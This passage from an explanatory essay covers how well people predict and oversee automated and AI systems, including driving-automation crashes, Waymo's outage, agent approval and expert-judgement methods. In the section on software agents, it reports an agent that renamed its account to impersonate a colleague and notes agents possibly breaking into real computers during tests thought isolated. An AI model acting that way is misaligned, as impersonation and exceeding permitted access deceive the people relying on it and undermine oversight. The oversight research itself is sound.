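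Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that most earlier experiments had missed this problem because they tested people and models on cases much like those in the training data. Their own experiments also included unfamiliar cases. People had help from a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. In one task they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, and in another they identified someone's profession from a short biography.

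People working with a model tended to do worse than the model alone on the familiar cases. The gap was smaller on the unfamiliar cases, and in predicting reoffending the people occasionally did slightly better than the model. But a model usually gets worse on unfamiliar cases, which would narrow the gap even if the people's judgment was no better.

How often people agreed with the model is more direct evidence. When predicting reoffending, people agreed with it less on unfamiliar cases, including when it was wrong, as an alert overseer should, but when identifying professions, they agreed with it more. Liu and colleagues had expected less agreement on unfamiliar cases in both tasks, and had expected people to have better intuitions about professions than about crime. People did change how much they relied on the model when cases were unfamiliar, but not always in the right direction.

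Agreement rates can't show whether participants noticed the shift. A participant may disagree with a prediction because it looks odd, without realising that the model has never seen a case like this one. This matters because someone who has noticed the shift can be suspicious of the next prediction too, even if it looks sensible.

Some participants could also change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. They found the model's help more useful, but their decisions were no better. When predicting reoffending, they were more likely to fixate on a defendant's age or race and less likely to identify the features that mattered most.

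Outside experiments, people often don't learn whether a model was right. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021) suggests they may instead judge it by how often it agrees with them. Agreement is least informative in unfamiliar conditions, where people most need it. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. A user who gets such questions right 95% of the time will disagree with the model 95% of the time and have a reason to investigate, but one who can only guess will agree with the wrong answer half the time.

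### What tests of newer models add

The language models in these experiments are now several generations old. In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe the examples as anecdotal, so the collection shows that the failures still happened but not how often.

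*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on many simple tests, most of the models' apparent mistakes came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions, so earlier work may have exaggerated how often models fail at easy tasks. But even on the corrected tests, almost every leading model made real mistakes on almost every test.

Small changes in wording can also still make models fail. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure of whether models succeed consistently on slightly different versions of an instruction. For instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88%, and that of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 83.1% to 40%. GPT-5 was far more consistent, so the problem seems to be shrinking in the best models.

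A model may behave differently even when nothing has changed. In July 2026, *Beyond accuracy* reported on twelve models that each did the same medical assessment job three times. Several were flawless whenever they finished the job but failed completely on at least one attempt. If a model fails one attempt in three, a user who tries it once has a 67% chance of not seeing a failure.

Overseers might predict an autonomous system's failures better by considering how common its material is than how hard it looks. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a system that carries out social science research, with and without human checks on its work. The checks made the most difference on a historical dataset that appears in few publications and has unusual conventions. This is consistent with language models being weakest on material unlike their training data, but the paper didn't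 measure that directly or test whether people could predict the failures.

There is less evidence about what people expect of newer models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o, released in 2024, would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. People therefore still expected a later model to resemble them, but the study didn't test whether they could predict its mistakes.

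The experiments on people's predictions also used single questions or short tasks, while a software agent may carry out a hundred steps. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the agent will finish all 100 without a mistake only 37% of the time. A manager who checks ten steps has a 90% chance of finding no mistakes, and could easily expect the rest of the job to go as well. No known study has tested how accurately people predict the failures of 2026's agents, or followed people through months of using one.

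## How overseers perform when a system meets new conditions

Nobody can predict all of a system's failures before it starts work, so someone usually has to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. Suppose an office manager's software agent is about to pay a supplier, and the account number on the invoice has changed since last month. To prevent a loss, she has to notice the new number, realize that the invoice may be fraudulent, decide to stop the payment, and cancel it before the money leaves the bank.

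*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. It points out that an overseer can intervene only if she understands that action is needed and has enough control to take it. For example, a manager who spots a fraudulent payment can't prevent it if she has no authority to cancel payments.

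### How the four stages combine

The manager has to get through all four stages (noticing, understanding, deciding and acting), so her chances at each one multiply. If she has a 90% chance of completing each stage once she reaches it, her chance of stopping the payment is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66%

Suppose she has never seen this kind of fraud, and her chance of noticing it falls to 60%. Her chance of stopping the payment is then 44%, and perfect performance at the other three stages would raise it only to 60%.

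The time each stage takes also adds up, and the total has to fit within the time before harm:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time before harm

New conditions can make overseers much slower to understand a problem and decide what to do. An experienced overseer recognises a familiar fault almost at once, as Klein's fire commanders recognised familiar fires, but has to reason through a new one. A manager may have all afternoon to do this, while a driver may have three seconds.

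### Why a drop in detection is hard to see

Noticing is especially difficult when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. An overseer flags 70% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones, so she catches 7 of the 10 and raises about

0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

false alarms. She judges 95% of all the actions correctly, but only about one flag in 72 points to a real danger.

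The system then moves into conditions that are new to her, and she now flags only 40% of the dangerous actions. She catches 4 and misses 6, twice as many as she missed before. She could hardly tell this from her workload, because she raises about 504 flags now, compared with about 507 before. Nearly all are false alarms in both cases.

She could catch more by becoming more suspicious, but this has a price, which signal detection theory can estimate. The theory separates how well someone can tell dangerous actions from safe ones, written d′, from how readily she raises an alarm:

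d′ = z(share of dangerous actions flagged) − z(share of safe actions flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The overseer's d′ is 2.17 in familiar conditions and 1.39 in the new ones. If the usual form of the theory holds, she can catch 7 dangerous actions again only if she flags about 19% of the safe ones.

| Result per 10,000 actions | Familiar conditions | New conditions | New conditions, more suspicious overseer |
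|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 500 | about 1,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

If each flag takes two minutes to check, the more suspicious overseer spends about 64 hours checking instead of 17. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises wherever danger is rare. An overseer who becomes worse at spotting danger has to accept either more harm or far more false alarms, and she may not know she faces this choice.

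### How automation removes the practice that people need

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why overseers are often badly prepared when they are needed most. She was writing mainly about people who supervise industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including taking over when something unusual happens. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases but no longer does the routine work that could have served as practice.

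Suppose a plant needs a person to take over once every 1,000 hours. An operator who works 1,800 hours a year will take over about twice a year. If engineers make the automation ten times more reliable, she will take over about once every five and a half years. The plant is then safer on most days, but she gets so little practice that she is a beginner at taking over, which is still her job.

Bainbridge describes how operators who only monitor a process can lose skills and knowledge, or never develop them. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Someone who has only monitored for years may overshoot too, and then be unable to tell whether the swings on her screen come from a fault or from her own corrections. She also finds it harder to recall how the plant behaves if she doesn't use that knowledge.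 Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

An operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system does not have that time and must act on very little information.

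Even watching for trouble is difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Companies sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

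Bainbridge's strongest point is that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than people can, people can't verify its decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and the company already thought their judgement inadequate. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". That description fits a plant where the computer balances dozens of readings every second, but it is too strong for many other jobs. An office manager can't read invoices as fast as an AI agent, but she can still phone a supplier about a changed account number.

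### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety operator in the driver's seat hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the timing of the final seconds. The table adds a calculated figure, the last moment when firm braking (7 m/s²) could have stopped a car travelling at 45 mph in time.

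| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The driving system detects the pedestrian |
| 1.4 seconds | Last chance to brake to a full stop (calculated) |
| About 1 second | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

An operator who saw the pedestrian as early as the sensors did would have had about four seconds to understand the danger and start braking. In the dark, she might have seen the pedestrian later, but the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The actual operator had spent much of the trip glancing down at her phone, and by the time she looked up, braking could have slowed the car but not stopped it in time.

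The pedestrian was crossing away from any crosswalk, and the driving system never correctly classified her or predicted her path. But people are familiar with the danger of someone walking across a road, so the crash is evidence of how well overseers notice danger and only weak evidence of how well they judge dangers they have never seen. It happened 19 minutes after the car started driving itself, so an overseer cannot be relied on to pay attention even for Bainbridge's half hour.

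The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber. The company did not let its system brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator to do it. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

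Both findings can be right. The operator could have put her phone away, but the investigators called long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. If such lapses are typical, a company should expect them from some of its operators, but Uber had removed most of the protections that would have compensated for them.

### Drivers who saw the danger and did nothing

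Drivers supervising an automated car can crash even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested drivers on a Swedish track in a Volvo that seemed to drive itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning. Of the 76 drivers in this test, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

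The researchers had told the drivers to supervise the car continuously and take over whenever necessary. They had also explained what the car couldn't handle, giving objects in the lane as an example. Sixty of the 76 drivers received this as detailed classroom training. Drivers who looked away too long or too often during the test also got reminders to watch the road.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) studied the same drivers more closely in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The object was briefly visible about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, then was hidden behind the car in front until about three seconds remained. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, from looking surprised to steering and braking. Some never put their hands on the wheel. Thirty of the drivers were told to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, but this made no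 difference to how they responded.

Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had realised too late, or never, that they needed to act themselves. They had noticed the object but misunderstood the situation. They may have trusted half an hour of faultless driving more than the instructions, much as people who learn from experience choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Attention also played a part, since 70% of the drivers who crashed had watched the road relatively little in the half hour before.

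All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car. The researchers asked about trust after the test, which weakens this evidence, because a driver who had just hit something might have explained it by saying that she had trusted the car. A closed track with two staff in the back seat may also have felt safer than a public road. With 76 drivers, the true crash rate in such a test could plausibly be from about 18% to 39%. The study is still strong evidence that clear instructions don't reliably make people act in time.

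Drivers also react later to hazards when they supervise a car than when they drive it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared the two in a simulator. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. When a hazard developed, supervising drivers made their first relevant move later than manual drivers, and with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers responded before the hazard had fully developed.

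People may get worse at supervising a system as they gain experience with it. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, describes 20 volunteers who drove cars with driver-assistance features for a month and became less attentive as they got used to them. Twenty people are too few to show how common this is, but the change makes sense if each uneventful trip gives drivers more reason to think they needn't watch.

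### When a whole fleet asks for help at once

Remote overseers can also receive many requests at once when many systems meet the same new conditions. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

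In its answers to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that some signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual level, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.

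The figure of 1,593 counts stops, not broken-down cars. One car could stop several times, and some stops were due to ordinary traffic or other drivers' behaviour. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Fewer than 64 therefore ended with someone moving the car, which fits the count of more than 60 that city officials gave in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

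Such delays can grow quickly. Suppose 10 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in all, and the cars normally send 15. If a power cut doubles this to 30, the queue grows by 10 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 10 minutes for an answer. The workers judge each intersection as quickly and as well as before, but most of their answers now come too late to keep traffic moving.

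A company that assumes its cars will need help independently will have too few staff when one event confuses them all. Similarly, a single fire at Browns Ferry damaged five cooling systems. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an official account of a later city hearing, reports Waymo's explanation that the surge in requests in San Francisco also slowed a backup, the company's hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* says city dispatchers called this hotline 31 times and emergency workers once waited 53 minutes.

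Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This seems right, though incomplete. Many safety experts would want a car to ask for help when it is unsure, and Waymo says the confirmations had worked in smaller outages. But the company relied on the same method in a large outage, where the number of requests made it a different kind of problem. Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

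Ships with no crew on board would depend on remote operators too. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covered 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that the unsafe actions operators might take cluster around handovers and emergencies. This clustering doesn't show how often operators make mistakes, and they have more chances to make them when they are in control. But it fits Bainbridge's argument, because some remote operators stay on standby until the ship's system alerts them to step in, so they enter an emergency without an up-to-date picture of what the ship is doing.

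### Approving what software agents do

People often oversee software agents by approving or refusing actions one at a time, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Some companies also have people approve finished work. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, says that Amazon has reportedly made senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by less senior ones. It also cites an eight-month study of an American technology company, in which higher productivity from AI came with mental fatigue and weaker decisions. Faster agents may therefore give reviewers more work to check and make them worse at checking it.

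A software company can easily count how often its users approve or interrupt an agent, but these counts are poor measures of oversight. In the example of 10,000 actions, the overseer approves 94.9% in familiar conditions and 95.0% in new ones, yet she lets through twice as many dangerous actions in the new conditions. A high approval rate may mean the overseer is careless, or just that nearly everything the agent proposes is safe. Similarly, a user who interrupts more often may have become more watchful, or the agent may be making more mistakes. To measure how many errors people catch, researchers need to know which actions were harmful. They can do this, for example, by planting harmful actions among the ordinary ones.

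Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original error typically appeared 18% of the way through the run, and typically a further 67% of the run passed before it produced a visible symptom. In a 100-step run with these figures, the error occurs at step 18 and isn't visible until about step 85, so an overseer who waits for a visible problem will have approved more than 60 steps that build on the error.

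In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Someone approving every action would have had to pick out those two from dozens of harmless ones.

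In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the job failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A human overseer might have done better, but the study doesn't test this. It covers only failures, so it can't show how often similar warning signs appear in successful runs, where they would cause false alarms. Also, a language model did the analysis after the jobs had failed, when evidence of a mistake is much easier to find.

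An overseer can also misjudge an action because she is wrong about where the agent is working. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that they had run tests in environments they wrongly believed were isolated from outside systems. An overseer who believes this may watch an agent break into a real computer and think the break-in is a harmless part of the test.

### What European law expects of overseers

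The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. Article 14 of the Act says that developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

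- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, an amending law has delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices.

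Critics argue that such rules assume abilities people don't have. Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the Volvo drivers knew their car couldn't handle objects in the lane, and more than a quarter still waited for it to act. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that putting a person in the loop doesn't ensure that she can intervene when necessary. In high-frequency trading, for instance, computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to step in.

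A rule that assumes too much can also do harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The Financial Times column calls this a "moral crumple zone", a phrase the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used in 2019. The nearest person can absorb the blame when a complicated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A bank could blame a bad decision on the clerk who approved it, even if she had ten seconds to check it and could not see how the system had reached it.

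Defenders reply that these failures come from bad arrangements, which people can change. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight depends on the overseer's skills, the technology and the organisation. An overseer needs training, a display that makes problems visible, and enough time and clear authority to act. The column gives the example of airline pilots, who learn how each mode of the automation can fail and occasionally fly by hand to keep up their skills.

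Some defenders go further and say that human judgement can do things no technical safeguard can. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reply to Bainbridge, argues that variability in human performance is indispensable, and that few of the usual safety measures would work without it. Wood and Rebera make a similar case for trained judgement, using military examples. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier, while a person sees a reason not to attack him. They argue that nobody can write this ability down as rules, because if someone could, engineers could build it into the machine.

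The defenders are persuasive about conditions that are new to the overseer but familiar to someone else. A trainer can put a pilot through a rare engine failure in a simulator because other pilots have already met it. The defenders' case is weaker when the conditions are new to everyone, because nobody has had the practice that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needed. Bainbridge pointed out that simulators can't reproduce a fault nobody knows about. She thought operators should instead practise general ways of solving problems, and she found it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

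How much we can reasonably ask of an overseer also depends on how much time she has. An official reviewing a refused loan can take a day to request more documents, so training and a clear display may be enough to make her review worthwhile. A driver with three seconds to react can't do the same, however good her judgement is. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised making the machine respond automatically and reliably. She concluded that engineers shouldn't build the system if they can't achieve that and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable.

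## Which methods improve judgement and oversight in new conditions

An overseer who may misjudge a new danger can try to improve her estimate, for example by asking several people instead of one. Her company can also change the system so that less depends on her estimate. Researchers have tested many ways of improving estimates, but mostly on questions with known answers or on familiar kinds of event, so we often have to infer how well these methods would work for new dangers.

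### Averaging several estimates

Suppose two engineers estimate how many of a new cable car's first 10,000 journeys will end in an emergency stop. One says 10, the other says 40, and the true number is 20. Their errors are 10 and 20, or 15 on average. The average of their estimates is 25, which is off by only 5, because one engineer guessed too low and the other too high.

If they had said 10 and 14, their errors would have been 10 and 6, or 8 on average. The average of their estimates, 12, is also wrong by 8. Averaging gains nothing here because both engineers erred in the same direction, but it costs nothing either. In general,

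|average estimate − truth| ≤ average of |estimate − truth|

so someone who can't tell which engineer is better has no reason to pick one at random. Rae and Alexander cite a 1989 review of experiments in which combining forecasts always improved them and often beat the best individual. Adding a weaker forecaster can also help, since she may know something the others don't. In one study of fantasy football, larger groups did better up to a point, after which each new member added more noise than information.

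How much a group gains depends on how closely its members' errors go together. If each person's typical error is σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of the average of n estimates is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Number of people | Errors unrelated (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% of one person's error | 82% | 93% |
| 12 | 29% | 74% | 90% |
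| 100 | 10% | 71% | 90% |

When people's errors are highly correlated, asking 100 people is hardly better than asking 12. Errors are likely to be highly correlated when a danger is new to everyone, because people without relevant experience tend to rely on the same past cases. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, taking the median couldn't correct the forecasts about artificial intelligence, since most participants had expected too little progress. Rae and Alexander advise against trying to correct for a shared error, because nobody knows its direction in advance.

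Some statisticians average several forecasters' probabilities and then push the result closer to 0% or 100%, which has made forecasts more accurate in some studies. One formula turns the average p into p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), so 10% becomes about 1%. This adjustment makes sense if each forecaster has different evidence that the danger is small. If they all rely on the same short accident-free record, the adjustment only makes the group more confident in a shared mistake.

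Someone working alone can average her own estimates. Rae and Alexander report some evidence that people become more accurate if they make a second estimate later or from different assumptions. The office manager could estimate her software agent's error rate from last month's invoices, estimate it again assuming those invoices were unusually easy, and average the two.

### Asking experts and combining their answers

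Analysts who need to estimate the probability of a rare danger often use expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining specialists' estimates. The wording of the questions affects the answers. According to Rae and Alexander, experts are less likely to cling to their first guess if the analyst asks for the lowest and highest plausible values instead of a best guess followed by a range. Numbers are also safer than phrases such as "medium likelihood", which mean different probabilities to different people. An analyst who describes operator errors at length but mechanical faults only briefly will tend to get answers dominated by operator errors.

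Discussion has mixed effects. Experts may correct one another's reasoning, or they may just adopt the most confident person's view. Discussion works well for riddles because everyone recognises the right answer once somebody says it, but nobody can recognise the right probability of a crash this way.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe a procedure called IDEA, which is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree. Experts answer alone, then see the other answers and discuss the reasons for them. Each expert then gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. In the older Delphi method, experts revise their answers over several rounds without talking to each other directly. Hanea and colleagues point out that answers in the Delphi method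 can converge without becoming more accurate.

Analysts can also go wrong when they combine experts' forecasts. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and includes no value that either expert thought likely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses this example to argue for averaging the experts' probabilities instead. The combined forecast then covers 0 to 11 and shows that the experts disagree.

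Averaging experts' probabilities can also improve the best guess. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but the median of their combined probability distribution was quite close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging probabilities. These questions all had known answers, so the gain is well established for ordinary technical questions but not for new dangers.

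### Cooke's method of weighting experts

A simple average gives every expert the same influence, even if some are much better than others. Roger Cooke developed a method, now called the Classical Model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Analysts have used it to study nuclear safety and food-borne disease, and it helped guide decisions during a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

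The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, answer ten questions:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected number | Anna | Ben |
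|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Between low and middle | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Ben is badly overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should miss only one. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula for measuring this mismatch:

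2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of questions, p is the share of answers expected in each row, and s is the actual share. The result is 1.5 for Anna and 15.0 for Ben. An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a mismatch at least this large would happen by chance if the expert's stated probabilities were right. It is about 0.68 for Anna and 0.002 for Ben.

Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by an informativeness score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. Even if Ben's ranges were narrow enough to make him twice as informative as Anna, she would get over 99% of the weight. The method can also exclude experts whose accuracy score is below a set minimum. Low scores are common. Cooke and colleagues report that about three-quarters of 530 experts would fail a standard statistical test of whether their probabilities were accurate.

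### Whether the weights improve forecasts

The best test of the combined forecast would be to compare it with the true answer to the question the experts were hired to answer. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that this is rarely possible, because analysts consult experts when nobody can observe the answer. Researchers therefore calculate the experts' weights from some of the test questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. With ten questions, they might set the weights on eight and check the result on the other two, then repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the two.

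Weighted forecasts did better than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and weighted forecasts did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to weighting would occur by chance less than once in five million tries.

The weighted forecasts scored better overall mainly because their ranges were narrower. On the questions set aside for checking, they had an average accuracy score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting, but they were far more informative. The overall score multiplies accuracy by informativeness, so a forecast that is twice as informative can score higher even if it is slightly less accurate. A narrower range may suit someone planning a budget, but someone worried about a rare disaster might reasonably prefer the wider range,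 because the extra width may include the disaster.

Weighting doesn't always help. In a study of surgical procedures, the weighted forecast did worse however many questions the researchers used to set the weights. The weights can also be unstable. Cooke (2008) acknowledged that with ten test questions, removing one could change the combined forecast's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

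Some earlier researchers had removed one question at a time and found less benefit. One comparison favoured weighting in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and another found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke argue that this kind of test is unfair to weighting. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and half the tosses are heads. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives the right forecast of 50%. If the researcher removes one tail and recalculates, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the chance of tails falls to

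(4/5 × 0.2) + (1/5 × 0.8) = 32%

The researcher then scores this forecast on the missing toss, a tail. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse, so the weights always shift towards whoever was wrong about the missing toss.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the real experts' answers within each study 1,000 times to create panels of imaginary experts. If the real experts were equally skilled, shuffling would make little difference. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. This is good evidence that some experts are better at judging their own uncertainty. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both validation papers, so independent tests would be valuable, and the data are public.

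### Whether skill on test questions carries over

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because real expertise is so hard to measure. Scores on test questions with known answers may depend mostly on skill at stating probabilities. An expert who knows little but gives suitably wide ranges could outscore one who knows a lot but is overconfident.

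Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to doubt that calibration on the test questions will carry over to the real ones. In his published response, also called *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), he objects that Bolger and Rowe ignored extensive public data on experts' performance. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shares some of Bolger and Rowe's doubts about test questions but disagrees that policymakers need a single representation of an uncertain quantity.

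Cooke's data contradict the claim that experts' scores are mostly noise, but they don't show whether skill on test questions carries over to the real question, because the questions used for checking are also test questions. Cooke and colleagues concede that the results might not extend beyond the test questions if experts differ because of something particular to those questions.

The gap between the test questions and the real question is likely to be widest for new dangers. An analyst can write test questions only about things that somebody has measured, so experts on a new kind of cable car would have to answer questions about old ones. An expert who gives suitably cautious ranges for steel cables may be just as cautious about a new synthetic cable, or she may not realise how differently it behaves. Weighting experts by their test results is a sensible choice when good test questions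 exist, but nobody has shown that it helps when the real question is unlike all of them.

More complicated methods have even less support. Rae and Alexander mention a review that found over 30 papers on maritime accidents that fed expert opinions into a Bayesian network, a type of probability model. Most claimed that this was more objective, but none gave evidence that it was more accurate.

### Starting from a reference class

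In reference class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, finds out how often they went wrong, and only then adjusts for what is special about the new case. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes being on a team that was writing a school textbook. Everyone expected to finish in about two years, but the team took eight. After they made their estimates, a colleague recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

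Much of the data for this method comes from construction. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined 258 transport projects and found that rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planned and roads 20% more. A planner with a new railway budgeted at $100 million can therefore start from an estimate of $145 million. This works because railways are common and their budgets tend to be too low.

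Choosing a reference class is harder for a new danger, and the choice matters more. The Space Shuttle is an encouraging example. The record of earlier rockets came much closer to NASA's later estimates of the Shuttle's risk than the managers' figure did, even though no earlier rocket was much like the Shuttle as a whole. But this is one case, judged after the accident, so it is weak evidence of how often people choose a good class beforehand.

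A cautious forecaster can try several reference classes, or groups of similar past cases. Suppose a new delivery drone could be classed with small aircraft that crash once in 100,000 flights or with hobby drones that crash once in 1,000. These rates are invented, but rates from real reference classes can differ by as much. The hundredfold gap is a reason not to treat either rate as a precise estimate for the new drone.

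### Calibration training

In calibration training, people answer many questions, state how sure they are of each answer, and then see how often they were right. Rae and Alexander report that this feedback can reduce consistent overestimates and underestimates and make experts less overconfident. They warn that using the training for forecasts assumes the skill carries over to questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

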